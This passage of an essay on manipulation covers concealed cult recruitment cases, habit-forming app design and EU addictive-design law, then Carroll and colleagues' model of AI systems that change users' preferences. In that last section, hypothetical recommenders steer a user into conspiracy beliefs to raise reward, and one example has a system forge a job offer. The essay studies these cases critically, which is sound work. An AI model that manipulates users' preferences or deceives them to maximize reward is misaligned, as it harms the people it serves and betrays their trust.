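In January 1979 two men at a bus stop in San Francisco invited David Molko to dinner. He was 27, had just passed the Pennsylvania bar examination, and was unsure what to do next. They said they lived in an "international community" of socially conscious people. When he asked whether they had a religious connection, they said no. The Supreme Court of California's *Molko v. Holy Spirit Assn* (1988) describes what followed, based largely on his account.

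After dinner the group drove him to a farm a few hours north. Exercise, lectures and discussions filled each day, and someone went with him wherever he walked. On his second day he asked again about religion and got the same answer. The next day a member mentioned that the group's teachings drew on Aristotle, Jefferson and the Reverend Moon. He said twice that he wanted to go back to the city, and each time they talked him into staying a little longer. On the twelfth day a member told him that he was with the Unification Church. He was confused and angry, but he stayed, later gave the church $6,000, and became a member.

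Tracy Leal, 19, had a similar experience that summer. She asked outright whether the group were "Moonies", and members denied it until her twenty-second day. Both sets of parents later hired deprogrammers, who seized Molko and Leal. The two then gave up the faith and sued the church for fraud.

The Supreme Court of California, with one judge dissenting, revived the fraud claims that the lower courts had dismissed. It held that a jury should be able to hear the claim, without finding that the church had brainwashed anyone. It reasoned that the constitution protects religious belief absolutely but allows some limits on religious conduct, and that hiding a church's identity to bring strangers into such a setting is conduct. A novice entering a monastery may submit to an equally intense regime, but she knows what she is entering. The court rejected Leal's separate claim that the church had imprisoned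 her. She had been free to leave but stayed because she feared her family would be damned, which the court treated as a matter of protected religious speech.

The Los Angeles Times' *Groups Debate Impact of ‘Moonie’ Court Ruling on Mainline Religions* quotes Marsha Addis, who thought the ruling was about informed consent. This is right in spirit, but the court declined to make missionaries obtain such consent, because it thought that requiring them to explain their religion's nature and way of life beforehand would burden religion more than letting people sue over lies. Under the ruling, Anna doesn't have to warn Priya about everything the church will ask of her, but she mustn't deny that it is a church.

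By their own account, Molko's recruiters also failed the test of hypothetical disclosure. A member told him that the deception was necessary because people who had heard bad stories about the church tended not to listen if they knew its name first. Anna's invitation named the group and still worked. Esther's parents had nothing to hide, and the test doesn't apply to Tomas because he had no recruiter.

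### Preaching openly, from above

In *Kokkinakis v. Greece* (1993), the European Court of Human Rights considered the case of missionaries who hid nothing. A Jehovah's Witness named Kokkinakis and his wife visited the wife of an Orthodox cantor in Crete and talked to her about their faith. Her husband called the police, and the Greek courts convicted Kokkinakis of proselytism. Greek law defined proselytism as trying to intrude on someone's religious beliefs in order to undermine them, for example by offering inducements, by fraud, or by exploiting a person's inexperience, trust or need.

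The European judges said that freedom of religion protects bearing witness to a faith but not improper proselytism. Their examples of improper methods included offering material or social advantages to gain converts and putting pressure on people in distress. The Greek courts had never explained how Kokkinakis had acted improperly, so the conviction violated his rights. One judge who disagreed with part of the reasoning thought the state should not police attempts to convert people at all.

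*Larissis v. Greece* (1998) concerned three Pentecostal air force officers who had been convicted of trying to convert both airmen under their command and civilians. The judges upheld the convictions concerning the airmen, because a subordinate may find it hard to end a conversation with an officer or to refuse him. They ruled against the convictions concerning the civilians, who were free to accept or reject what they heard. One civilian's marriage had broken down, but the judges did not think her distress alone made the officers' approach improper.

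The officers were open with everyone about their faith, so disclosure can't explain the difference between the two groups of listeners. The process test can explain it, since the airmen had much less power to stop. This version of the test is demanding because an influencer can fail it without making a threat, if rank alone makes it hard for listeners to stop. By the same standard, Anna's invitation would be more troubling if she were Priya's manager.

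### The dissolution of the Unification Church in Japan

Concealed recruitment was also part of the Japanese government's case against the Unification Church. In October 2023 the government asked a court to dissolve the church, arguing that members had approached people without saying who they were and had then solicited large sums. The request came after a man shot dead the former prime minister Shinzo Abe in July 2022. According to The Straits Times' *Japan high court upholds dissolution order for Unification Church*, the man admitted to a grudge against the church over his mother's ruinous donations.

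The Tokyo District Court ordered the Unification Church's dissolution in March 2025, and the Tokyo High Court upheld the order on 4 March 2026. The Japan News' *Tokyo High Court Upholds Unification Church Dissolution Order; Liquification Process to Begin* (2026) reports that the district court put the amount taken from victims over some forty years at about 20.4 billion yen. The church objected that about 18.6 billion yen of this came from settlements, and that it had reformed.

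On 22 June 2026 the Supreme Court rejected the church's last appeal against dissolution, according to Jiji Press's *Japan Top Court Finalizes Dissolution Order for Unification Church*. Japanese courts had dissolved religious bodies over crimes before, but never over civil wrongs. A French report, *La Cour suprême confirme la dissolution de la secte Moon au Japon*, adds that the judges saw a risk of further harm, thought no other remedy would be effective, and considered the effect on believers' religious life only indirect.

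The church loses its legal status and tax privileges, and a liquidator will use its assets to compensate victims. Its followers can still worship together. The courts focused on donations, which let them act without deciding whether anyone's faith was genuine, so their rulings are poor evidence about whether the church manipulated people into believing. A member may have come to the faith much as Priya did and still have faced unlawful pressure to hand over her savings.

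### Learning the truth before committing

Molko and Leal both knew the church's identity by the time they formally joined. The church argued that its earlier lies therefore no longer mattered, and Justice Anderson, the dissenting judge, largely agreed. He thought that a convert who learns of a deception and can still think it over can make the belief his own, however it began. As evidence that Molko could do this, he noted that Molko had complained about the lectures, had threatened to hit a member who was following him, and still doubted that Moon was the Messiah. The majority thought that the truth might have come too late if indoctrination had already left Molko unable to respond independently, and that a jury should decide whether it had.

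Both opinions depend on whether Molko still had the capacity to refuse. But a person with intact judgment can still be in a poor position to use it. Molko had spent nearly two weeks almost entirely among members, and he heard the truth from people who had a ready excuse for having lied. When his parents flew in from Florida some weeks later, they stayed a week but saw him for only a few hours, always with members present. By then the group had taught him that his parents were agents of Satan. CREST, a British research centre on security threats, describes how converts come to see a group more realistically only after they have made sacrifices for it, which make it harder to leave.

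There is a reasonable case for a church to delay giving its name if newspapers have lied about it, because people who recognize the name may not give it a fair hearing. Wine tastings hide labels for a similar reason, but the tasters have agreed to this and can judge the wine by its taste. Molko had not agreed to any concealment, and the group withheld the fact that mattered most for judging its lectures, which was that they were meant to lead him to Moon.

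Suppose that 5 in 100 strangers would accept a dinner invitation from the church if it gave its name. When it withholds the name, 40 accept, and 15 of them stay after learning it. At least 10 of those 15 joined only because the church delayed giving its name. We can't tell from these numbers whether the delay overcame a prejudice or gave the group time to make leaving difficult. It would help to know how many of the 15 would still want to be members after a month at home.

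Disclosure at the first meeting matters even when the convert learns the truth before he commits himself. The early lie deprives him of the chance to refuse the weeks that follow, and later disclosure can't restore that chance. Whether the lie also makes his faith less his own depends on what happens once he knows. Suppose Ben goes home for two months when he hears the truth, reads what the church's critics say, argues about it with his sister, and then joins. His faith is now about as much his own as Priya's, though he may never forgive the organizers for those three weeks. If he instead hears the truth at the camp on a Friday night, from the friends who lied to him, and the next lecture starts at nine on Saturday, he has technically learned it before committing but has had little chance to consider it.

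## Habit-building apps: chosen prompts and the company's interest

People who install an app to learn a language or get fit know far more about what they are joining than Ben did. They usually have their own goal and agree to let the app push them towards it. But some come to want something they didn't want at the start, and the company behind the app profits from that.

### From a language to a number

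In January, Joan's son gets engaged to a woman from Porto, and Joan installs an app to learn Portuguese so she can talk to the bride's parents at the wedding in September. The app offers to remind her every evening at seven, and she accepts. A counter shows how many days in a row she has completed a lesson, but she pays little attention to it.

For the first few weeks the app does what Joan hoped. The reminder cues her to do a ten-minute lesson, which earns her points and a burst of music. Nir Eyal, whose book *Hooked* (2014) teaches designers to make products habit-forming, describes a cycle in which a trigger prompts an action, the user gets a reward that varies, and she then invests something in the product that brings her back. Joan never knows exactly how many points a lesson will earn, which makes her keener to find out. After a month she reaches for the phone at seven whether or not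 it buzzes. Her investment is the streak, which stands at sixty days in March.

Joan gains points by doing lessons, but she also has a streak that she loses if she skips a day, and the possible loss grows daily. If she had skipped the fourth day, she would have lost a three-day streak, but skipping a day in May would end a streak of four months. The app now sends her evening messages warning that her streak ends at midnight. The smokers who signed deposit contracts also stood to lose something, but they had chosen the stake, whereas Joan's built up without her deciding to risk it.

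In May she reaches the past tense. Those lessons take her fifteen minutes and she often fails them, and a failed lesson doesn't count towards the streak. So she goes back to a two-minute lesson on greetings that she mastered in January and repeats it every evening for three weeks, even when she has time to spare. She is now pursuing the streak instead of Portuguese. Before this, nobody could have told from her behaviour which of the two she was after, because the lessons that extended her streak also taught her something.

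In June she has flu for two days and loses a 150-day streak. She knows as much Portuguese as she did before she fell ill, but she doesn't open the app again for five weeks.

Silverman and Barasch (2023), in *On or Off Track*, studied reactions like this one in seven experiments with more than 4,000 participants, according to INSEAD Knowledge. They defined a streak as doing something at least three times in a row, and varied whether a log showed people an intact streak or a broken one. People whose log showed an intact streak were more likely to carry on, regardless of what they had actually done. A broken streak discouraged people more if they blamed themselves for the break, and less if they could "repair" the streak. The two researchers had become curious about streaks because of a man who suddenly stopped bothering with something he had been tracking. It no longer seemed important to him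 because he had forgotten to log it the week before, according to the University of Delaware's *Lerner Professor Researches How Streaks Motivate Us*.

Silverman and Barasch's explanation is that people treat keeping a logged streak as a goal in itself. If so, Joan's preferences have changed as well as her habits, since she now wants something that meant nothing to her in January. The experiments measured what people chose to do next, so they can't show how strongly someone feels about a streak after five months.

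People also keep streaks without a company encouraging them. Discover describes Jon Sutherland, who ran at least a mile every day for over 52 years, and Meg Roh, who surfed daily for seven years through illness and storms. For people like them, the unbroken run may be much of the point, whereas Joan wanted to talk to her son's new family.

### Approving of the goal, the means and the routine

Joan has approved of learning Portuguese throughout. But the endorsement test also has to cover the app's methods and the routine she ended up with, and approving of the goal doesn't automatically mean approving of either. She agreed to the reminder but only failed to object to the counter, which is enough for the lenient version of prior endorsement but not for the strict one. Nobody asked her about three weeks of greetings, and she would have found that routine ridiculous if someone had described it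 to her in January.

A runner might resent an app's nagging messages and still be glad that she runs. Ashton and Franklin mention people who dislike exercise and dislike that about themselves. An exercise app might get such a person to enjoy running, or it might get her to run three times a week while she still hates it. The app's records would look the same in both cases, but she would have the preference she wanted only in the first. She might be content with the second if she cared only about her heart health.

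One of the largest experiments on exercise habits suggests that habit-building programmes often change what people do without changing much else. In *Megastudies improve the impact of applied behavioural science* (2021), Milkman, Gromet and colleagues randomly assigned 61,293 members of an American gym chain to test 54 four-week digital programmes. The programmes used different combinations of features such as reminders, planning and small rewards. About 45 percent of them significantly increased weekly gym visits, by between 9 and 27 percent. Only 8 percent, about four of the 54, still had a detectable effect after the four weeks ended.

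Smaller lasting effects may have gone undetected in individual programmes. When the researchers pooled the programmes that had worked, they found that some of the effect lasted after the programmes ended, in about the proportion they expected from earlier studies. Still, Carnegie Mellon University quotes Gretchen Chapman, one of the researchers, as saying that exercise "is hard to change and this change is hard to endure". A member who goes to the gym more often for a month and then stops probably does not want exercise more than she did before.

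The best programme gave people an extra reward worth a few cents for coming back after a missed workout. This encouraged them to recover from a lapse, whereas a streak counter gives them a reason to give up. Impartial judges failed to predict which programmes would do best. If they can't foresee how a technique will affect people, Joan certainly couldn't when she installed the app, so her prior approval of the means never counted for much.

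The app could have asked Joan again later. Ashton and Franklin suggest that a recommender could tell users what it has inferred about their preferences and let them correct it. In May, the app could have told Joan that she had repeated the same lesson for three weeks, and asked whether she wanted an easier route into the past tense or no counter at all. She could then have approved or rejected the routine itself, knowing what it was like.

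### The regret test

Eyal has proposed a "regret test" for designers. Under this test, designers ask whether users would still do what the design encourages if they knew everything the designer knows, and whether they would regret doing it. If users would regret it, the company shouldn't build the feature. Eyal suggests finding out by asking a sample of users.

The rule combines idealized approval with hypothetical disclosure, and in theory it is quite strict. The company's records would show that a user who repeats a lesson she has mastered learns almost nothing. If she knew this, she would probably regret spending three weeks on such repetition, so a counter that rewards it should fail under the rule.

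In practice the company decides which users to ask about regret, when to ask them, and what to tell them first. Suppose 1,000 people install the app and 300 still use it after six months. If 30 of those 300 regret it, a survey of current users gives a regret rate of 10 percent. But if 280 of the 700 who left also regret it, the rate among everyone who installed the app is 31 percent. The company can easily reach current users but has little commercial reason to track down the people who left.

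The wording of the question also matters. If the company asks Joan at midnight in May whether she regrets that day's lesson, she will say no, because it took two minutes and kept her 120-day streak going. The counter has given her a reason to regret skipping a lesson, and she can avoid that regret only by using the app. She may not regret the routine as a whole until September, when she greets the bride's father perfectly but can't follow his answer.

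None of this is an objection to the question Eyal wants designers to ask. An outside researcher could ask it of people who had quit the app as well as those who still used it, show them the company's records first, and ask about months instead of single evenings. But the researcher would need the company's data, and a company that expected unfavorable answers would have little reason to share it.

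### The same devices in a social feed

Joan's neighbour Colin installed a video app to see clips of his grandchildren. It sends him notifications, counts his likes, and rewards him unpredictably with something funny. He now watches strangers' videos for two hours most evenings. Joan's app uses largely the same techniques, but Colin never asked anyone to change his habits.

Joan can also hold the company to her goal, because she can find out in an afternoon how much Portuguese she has learned. Colin never said what he wanted beyond the clips of his grandchildren, so the company can always say that two hours a night must be what he likes.

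Many people in Colin's position don't seem to approve of their own routine. For *Digital Addiction* (2022), the economists Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song recruited about 2,000 American adults with Android phones. They tracked how long participants spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, and paid a randomly chosen group to cut down for three weeks. That group's daily use fell by 56 minutes while they were paid, and was still down by 19 minutes over the next three weeks and 12 minutes over the three weeks after that. The researchers take this persistence as evidence that use is habit-forming.

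They also gave some participants a tool for setting daily limits on their own use, without paying them to use it. Over twelve weeks, people who had the tool spent 22 fewer minutes a day on the apps, or 16 percent less time. Like the smokers who signed deposit contracts, those who set limits apparently expected to have trouble controlling themselves. Using these results and an economic model, the researchers estimate that self-control problems account for 31 percent of social media use.

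The 31 percent estimate depends on the model, and the experiment took place in spring 2020, when the pandemic kept many people at home. The limits are more direct evidence, because participants set them voluntarily. They suggest that much of what people do on a feed fails the endorsement test by their own standards, even though nobody forced them to open it.

Joan's app has an advantage over Colin's because she asked for help, but it can lose that advantage. During her three weeks of greetings, she was spending time on the app for its rewards, much as Colin was with his. Her January request justified the reminders only as long as they served what she had asked for.

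### Influence that survives disclosure

Joan has always known what the counter is for. The number it shows is accurate, and the company would lose little by adding a line that read "We show you this number so that you come back tomorrow". Experiments on nudges suggest that such a line often makes little difference to a nudge's effect.

In *Warning: You Are About to Be Nudged* (2015), Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues asked people to fill in a hypothetical advance directive, a record for doctors of the treatment someone would want if she became too ill to say. Some people got a form with the choice to prolong life where possible already selected, and others got one with the choice to put comfort first already selected. The researchers told some participants about the preselection before they started, and told others afterwards and let them revise their answers. The preselected choice still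 influenced both groups.

Participants in that experiment knew they were not making a real decision. Bruns, Kantorowicz-Reznichenko and colleagues used real money in *Can Nudges Be Transparent and Yet Effective?* (2018), in which people decided how much to contribute to climate protection. A preset amount raised contributions, and telling people that it might influence them, what it was meant to achieve, or both did not significantly change this effect. In *Ethically Deployed Defaults* (2016), Steffel, Williams and Pogacar found that disclosure did little to weaken a default, and that getting people to think through their own preferences weakened it more.

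These results support using nudges openly, because they show that defaults don't depend on secrecy. They give less support to using hypothetical disclosure as a test for manipulation. An influence might survive disclosure because the person approves of it, because she doesn't care either way, or because knowing about it doesn't help her resist. The third case is like an optical illusion in which two equal lines still look unequal after someone has measured them. An influence of that kind passes the test, and so does a reminder that Joan is glad to get.

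So if an influence survives disclosure, that shows only that it didn't need to be hidden. One way to find out whether people accept the influence is to offer them an easy way out. If most users leave a reminder on when they could turn it off with one tap, they probably accept it. The participants in the phone study presumably knew that social media held their attention, yet when the researchers gave them a way to restrict themselves, they used it. The disclosure test can't detect this kind of objection, where someone fully understands an influence and would still gladly be rid of it.

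The experiments on announced nudges also concerned single decisions, so no participant stood to lose a 150-day streak. The company gives up nothing by announcing on the first day that a counter will appear, because the count is still zero.

### The law on addictive design

In autumn 2026 the European Commission proposed two laws that deal with such features, the KIDS Act for minors and the Digital Fairness Act for consumers in general. According to *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026), the term "addictive design" had never before appeared in the operative provisions of an EU legislative text.

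The Digital Fairness Act, which the Commission published on 11 November, would let users turn off features that encourage excessive or compulsive use. Kennedy van der Laan's *European Commission Publishes Proposal For The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) gives as examples autoplay and notifications that don't directly relate to what the user does on the service. Joan's reminder relates to her own lessons, so it might fall outside the rule, but the rule would probably cover her streak. Pplware's *Strava e Duolingo*, citing WIRED, reports that users could switch off streaks in the language app Duolingo and the exercise app Strava.

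The proposal also contains a general ban on interfaces "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers", as EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains, and the Commission could fine companies up to 6 percent of their worldwide turnover for widespread infringements. But for addictive features, an authority wouldn't have to prove manipulation. National Law Review's *The Digital Fairness Act* notes that breaking the rules on these features would be unfair in itself, whether or not the feature was likely to distort the average consumer's decision. A regulator could therefore act without working out what Joan would have done if she had never seen the counter. This avoids having to choose a baseline, but it treats a counter that helps someone the same as any other.

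An off switch lets users stop a feature, as the process test requires, but the feature runs until they use the switch. Kathleen Van Brempt, a Belgian member of the European Parliament quoted in The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams*, objects that this leaves the responsibility with users while the design undermines their choice. Her group wants addictive features to start only after explicit consent. EDRi's *Breaking the Extractive Digital Business Model* (2026), a position paper from a digital rights organisation, had already argued that features that encourage people to spend time or money should be off by default.

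Asking for explicit consent would fit the endorsement test better, because users would be agreeing to the means and not just the goal. But it might not have helped Joan. In January she would probably have agreed to a harmless-looking counter, and by May she would have hesitated to switch it off, even with one tap, because she would have lost her 120-day count. She would have had a freer choice if the company had asked her again after a few months and promised to keep her count in case she changed her mind.

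Parliament and the member states have yet to agree on the proposal, which would apply only twelve months after entering into force. The Digital Services Act already applies, and the Commission has used it against the largest social platforms. Fakti.bg's *EU proposes measures to tackle dependence on social media* reports a preliminary finding in July 2026 that infinite scrolling, autoplay, notifications and personalised recommendations on Facebook and Instagram may break that law. According to Pplware, the Commission had earlier objected to similar features on TikTok, and in November it said the "rabbit hole" effect of TikTok's main feed also violated the rules.

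People in the United States have sued over harm they say such designs caused. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded $6 million to a 20-year-old woman who had used their platforms since childhood. She said their design had addicted her and damaged her mental health. A New Mexico jury had just ordered Meta to pay $375 million under the state's consumer protection law, though that case was mainly about child safety and what Meta had told the public about it. The Los Angeles verdict doesn't bind juries in other cases. Both cases concerned children on social media, so they offer little guidance about an adult who asks a company to remind her to study.

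### Whether the company's motive matters

Barasch considers streaks a "win-win". She told the University of Colorado Boulder (2023) that users who log what they do are usually trying to accomplish something, and that their engagement "means money for the business". This describes Joan well until April. In May she was no longer learning, but she still opened the app every evening, so the company still benefited.

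Suppose a public library had made the app instead, with the same lessons, messages and counter, and earned nothing from it. Joan would have repeated the same greetings and given up after the same bout of flu. If each of the four tests depends only on what happened to her and what she knew, its result is the same for the library as for the company. Anyone who thinks the company manipulated her but the library would not have must be relying on something else, most obviously motive.

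Motive alone is a poor guide to whether an influence is manipulative. Hugo's wife conditioned him in his sleep out of love, and she still manipulated him. Many people who sell running shoes hope their customers will take up running, and nobody minds. It is also hard to say how the library's better intentions would have benefited Joan on any single evening in May.

If librarians noticed that people were repeating lessons they had already mastered, they would have good reason to stop counting those lessons. The company, noticing the same thing, would have a reason to keep counting them if stopping would drive people away. Albert, Sax and Helberger (2026) argue that manipulative and addictive patterns "predictably stem from the incentives of engagement-driven business models".

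Nobody at the company has to intend this. Its designers might try two versions of the evening message on different users and keep whichever brings more of them back the next day. After fifty such trials, the app would be very good at bringing people back, but it would teach Portuguese only as well as that requires. Joan consented to the app in January, and the company would since have changed it fifty times, each time for a reason unrelated to her goal. On Klenk's account, which doesn't require intent, this could count as manipulation.

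The company's interest therefore seems to matter mainly as evidence. It gives outsiders reason to expect trouble wherever the user's goal and the company's income diverge, and to look there first. Gorin would probably give it more weight, since he thinks an influencer who cares only about what works can manipulate someone even when her reasoning is sound. Some people would agree with him about Joan, and say that the company used her even if it did nothing the library wouldn't have done. Using her may well be a wrong, but it isn't obviously the same wrong as manipulating her.

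Treating the company's interest as evidence is useful because an outsider can check it without guessing at anyone's intentions. If one version of a message brought more people back and another taught them more, she can ask which one the designers kept. She can also ask what the app does when a user reaches her goal, and how the company gets paid. If Joan had paid a single fee, due on the day she could hold a ten-minute conversation in Portuguese, the company would have had a financial reason to get her past the greetings.

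## A conspiracy feed and a personal trainer with identical mathematics

Joan's language app and Colin's video feed used much the same techniques and differed mainly in what each user had asked for. This suggests that we could decide whether an influence was acceptable by recording what a person wants before and after it, and how strongly, and then applying a rule to those numbers. Carroll and colleagues (2024) give a pair of examples that count against any such method.

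Bob uses a feed that could show him conspiracy theories, which would turn him into a conspiracy theorist. He currently wants it never to show him any, even if he becomes a believer. If he did become one, he would want it always to show them, even if he later stopped believing. Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and her training app can nudge her to work out. While she is tired, she doesn't want a nudge. Once she has worked out and has more energy, she wants the app to nudge her even when she is tired, though she knows she won't want it then.

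Most people would say the feed should leave Bob alone, and many would say the app should nudge Diana. But Carroll and colleagues describe both cases with the same numbers.

### Two selves and two actions

A Markov decision process is the standard model of a system that makes decisions step by step. It has one reward function, which assigns a number to each thing that can happen. The DR-MDP has a separate reward function for each state of mind the person could be in:

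$$M=\langle \mathcal{S},\Theta,\mathcal{A},\mathcal{T},\{R_\theta\}_{\theta\in\Theta}\rangle$$

Here $\mathcal{S}$ contains the situations that can arise in the outside world, $\Theta$ the cognitive states the person can reach, and $\mathcal{A}$ the actions the system can take. The transition function $\mathcal{T}$ gives the probability of each next situation and cognitive state, given the current ones and the system's action. $R_\theta$ contains the ratings the person would give in cognitive state $\theta$, including ratings of things that happen while she is in another state. So Bob can rate, today, a future in which he happily watches conspiracy videos.

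In both examples the outside situation never changes, and the person has only two possible selves, the original and the changed. If the system influences the person at one step, the changed self is present at the next, and otherwise the original self is. The two selves' ratings are as follows.

| Who is rating | System does nothing | System influences |
|---|---|---|
| Original self (Bob now, or Diana tired) | 10 | −100 |
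| Changed self (Bob as a conspiracy theorist, or Diana energized) | −100 | 100 |

A policy is best for a particular self if it gets the highest total score when that self rates every step. Carroll and colleagues call a case normatively ambiguous if no single policy is best for every self the person could become. This case is ambiguous because it is best for the original self if the system never acts, and best for the changed self if the system always acts.

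### Which self does the rating

Suppose the system acts for three steps, starting with the original self. The table shows the ratings for constant influence and the total for constant inaction.

| Who rates each step | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Total for influence | Total for inaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The self present at that step | −100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 30 |
| The initial self | −100 | −100 | −100 | −300 | 30 |
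| The final self | 100 | 100 | 100 | 300 | 30 |

In the first row, Bob is still his original self when the first conspiracy video arrives, so he rates it −100. By the second video he is a conspiracy theorist and welcomes it.

The result in the first row depends on how far ahead the system plans. Over two steps, influence earns −100 + 100 = 0 and inaction earns 20, so inaction is better. Over $H$ steps, influence earns $100(H-1)-100$ and inaction earns $10H$, so influence is better from the third step onwards. Bob's initial dislike reduces the total reward by 100 once, while each later step adds 90 more than inaction would. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for people who can't change back. If the changed self gives higher ratings on average than the original self ever could, a system that maximizes these ratings will bring about the change, provided it plans far enough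 ahead.

Limiting the system to planning two steps ahead would protect Bob, but it wouldn't prevent influence that is rewarded immediately. A misleading headline gets a click today but reduces the reader's trust in the platform later, and YouTube explored longer planning partly to avoid such clickbait. A two-step limit would also keep the system from getting Diana to exercise.

One could also object that −100 is too mild. If Bob dreads becoming a conspiracy theorist, his rating of the first video should reflect everything that follows, and should be lower the further ahead the system plans. Carroll and colleagues reply that the conspiracy theorist could then raise his own ratings to outweigh those of the original Bob, who could lower his again, and so on without end.

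Adding up the ratings of different selves also assumes they use the same scale. In another of the paper's examples, the original self rates inaction 5 and influence 0, while the changed self rates inaction 25 and influence 20. Both selves prefer inaction. But over three steps inaction totals 15, while influencing twice and then stopping totals 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. A system that maximizes the total will therefore do something neither self wants, because the changed self gives everything higher scores.

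### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a designer could give the system. The table applies them to the three-step example.

| Objective | Whose ratings count | Inaction | Constant influence | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The self present at each step | 30 | 100 | Influence |
| Final reward | The self present at the end | 30 | 300 | Influence |
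| Initial reward | The self present at the start | 30 | −300 | Inaction |
| Natural shifts reward | The self who would have been present at each step without the system | 30 | −300 | Inaction |
| Constrained real-time reward | The self present at each step, but the system must not change how the person develops | 30 | Not allowed | Inaction |
| Myopic reward | The present self, looking only one step ahead | 10 at the first step | −100 at the first step | Inaction |
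| Privileged reward | One self that the designer chooses | 30 (original) or −300 (changed) | −300 (original) or 300 (changed) | Depends on the choice |
| ParetoUD | Every self, each of whom must find the policy at least as good as inaction | Allowed | Not allowed | Inaction |

Every row applies to Diana as it does to Bob, so anyone who would leave Bob alone and nudge Diana will find that seven of the objectives each give the wrong answer about one of them. Under privileged reward, a designer could get both answers right by choosing the original Bob and the energized Diana. But the designer would need to know that one self was a conspiracy theorist and the other had just exercised, and the numbers don't include this information.

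Some of the four tests have counterparts among the eight objectives. Initial reward corresponds to prior endorsement and final reward to later endorsement. Privileged reward corresponds to idealized endorsement if the chosen self is calm and fully informed. Natural shifts reward and constrained real-time reward both use the natural-trajectory test's baseline. The process and disclosure tests have no counterpart, because none of the objectives depends on how the change came about or whether anyone disclosed it.

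Initial reward protects Bob here, but it isn't a safe objective in general. It would have locked in Charlie's unhealthy thinking, and it can also favour pushing someone into a change he will hate. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy, but he does nothing about it. His AI assistant could motivate him to start, but he would then find he can't stand the life. Under initial reward, the assistant's best policy is to make him a poet and keep him one, although he would then rate each step −10.

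### Why only inaction satisfies every self

The last objective in the table comes from a requirement that Carroll and colleagues call unambiguous desirability. A policy $\pi$ meets it if every self the person could become rates the policy at least as highly as inaction:

$$EU_\theta(\pi)\ \ge\ EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}})\quad\text{for all }\theta\in\Theta,$$

where $EU_\theta$ is the expected total of the ratings by self $\theta$. Suppose a policy influences Bob on $k$ of the three steps. The original Bob's total is

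$$10(3-k)-100k=30-110k,$$

and inaction gives him 30. So he loses 110 for every step on which the system influences him, and only $k=0$ meets the requirement. A policy that acts at random doesn't avoid this, because any chance of influence lowers his expected total. The conspiracy theorist would gain 200 from each such step, but his gain can't make up for the original Bob's loss, because each self has a veto.

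ParetoUD adds that the system should choose, from the policies that meet the requirement, one that can't be improved for any self without making it worse for another. This makes no difference here because inaction is the only policy left.

The requirement extends an idea from the debate about nudges. According to Carroll and colleagues, L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein proposed in 2019 that a nudge is legitimate if the person judges herself better off afterwards. Richard Pettigrew objected in *Nudging for Changing Selves* (2022) that the nudge may have manipulated that judgment, and suggested that she should approve of the nudge both before and after it.

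Some influence passes even this strict requirement. In another of the paper's examples, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. An AI system could persuade Taylor to do either, and the undecided Taylor, the cook and the teacher would all agree that staying undecided is the worst outcome. The requirement therefore allows the system to push Taylor into either career, but it doesn't limit how. The system could give honest advice or forge a job offer from a school, and both methods would pass as long as all three selves gave the same ratings.

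### No rule can give both answers

Carroll and colleagues claim that even if there is exactly one right way to behave in a normatively ambiguous case, the mathematical structure of the model may not be enough to identify it. They point out that Bob's model becomes Diana's if we replace "conspiracy theorist" with "energized" and "show conspiracy theories" with "nudge". A rule that uses only the model's structure has the same input in both cases, so it must give the same output. If the right output is inaction for Bob and a nudge for Diana, the rule is wrong about one of them.

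This applies to the eight rules in the table and to rules nobody has thought of yet, but not to a rule that mentions conspiracy theories by name. Carroll and colleagues accept that a designer could easily write such a rule for two simple examples. But they doubt that anyone could write a rule in advance that acceptably handled every way a social media platform might steer its users, such as toward particular hobbies, holidays or political parties.

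The argument also depends on the intuition that the app should nudge Diana, and Carroll and colleagues aren't sure that it should. They rate leaving her alone as more or less acceptable and nudging her as hard to assess, since it may be paternalistic to bother someone who wants to be left in peace. They assume that nudging is right only for the sake of argument. Someone who thinks that no system should ever influence people against their present wishes can consistently answer both cases the same way. A single case in which influence is acceptable despite ratings like these would refute that view. A starving patient who refuses treatment and is later glad that her doctors insisted may be a more convincing case than Diana's.

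### Does the model leave out too much?

A critic might say that the two cases look identical only because the model is too crude, starting with its numbers. A tired woman would probably find a nudge annoying rather than dreadful, so suppose Diana rates it −5 instead of −100. Over two steps, nudging her now earns more real-time reward than leaving her alone, by 95 to 20, while leaving Bob alone is still better, by 20 to 0. Real-time reward then gives the intuitive answer in both cases.

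But this works only because the system plans exactly two steps ahead. When it plans three or more steps ahead, real-time reward favours influencing both of them, and the new number doesn't change the best policy under any of the other objectives. How strongly someone objects beforehand is also a poor guide to whether the influence is acceptable, since some people only mildly dislike conspiracy theories and some loathe being told to exercise.

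A modeller could also include Bob's state of mind as one more fact about the situation, which would let a single reward function cover everything but would add no information. She would still have to decide which version of Bob rates each video, and if she chose Bob as he is at the time, she would be using real-time reward again.

The more serious version of the objection is that a good model would include everything relevant to the decision, so the result only shows that this model is a bad one. Carroll and colleagues concede that the result depends partly on the model being incomplete, but they reply that including everything relevant will be very hard in practice, especially in the form of ratings. The methods developers use to learn what people want don't separate preferences from beliefs, moods and biases. For example, developers may infer from people's clicks that people prefer clickbait.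 So developers could easily end up with the same or nearly the same numbers for two cases that differ in the ways that matter.

This is a good reply to anyone who hopes to solve the problem by measuring preferences more accurately, but a weaker one to someone who wants to add other kinds of facts. A feed's operator can check its records to see which videos it showed Bob and which it left out, without asking him to rate anything. The result is therefore best understood as a limit on models that represent only preferences.

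### Variables that would separate Bob from Diana

To see what is missing, suppose it is 1970 and the feed persuades Bob that tobacco companies are secretly deceiving the public about smoking, as an American judge later found they were. Suppose also that Diana's app gets her off the couch by falsely telling her that it has detected a problem with her heart. The ratings could be the same as before, but many people would now object more to the app than to the feed.

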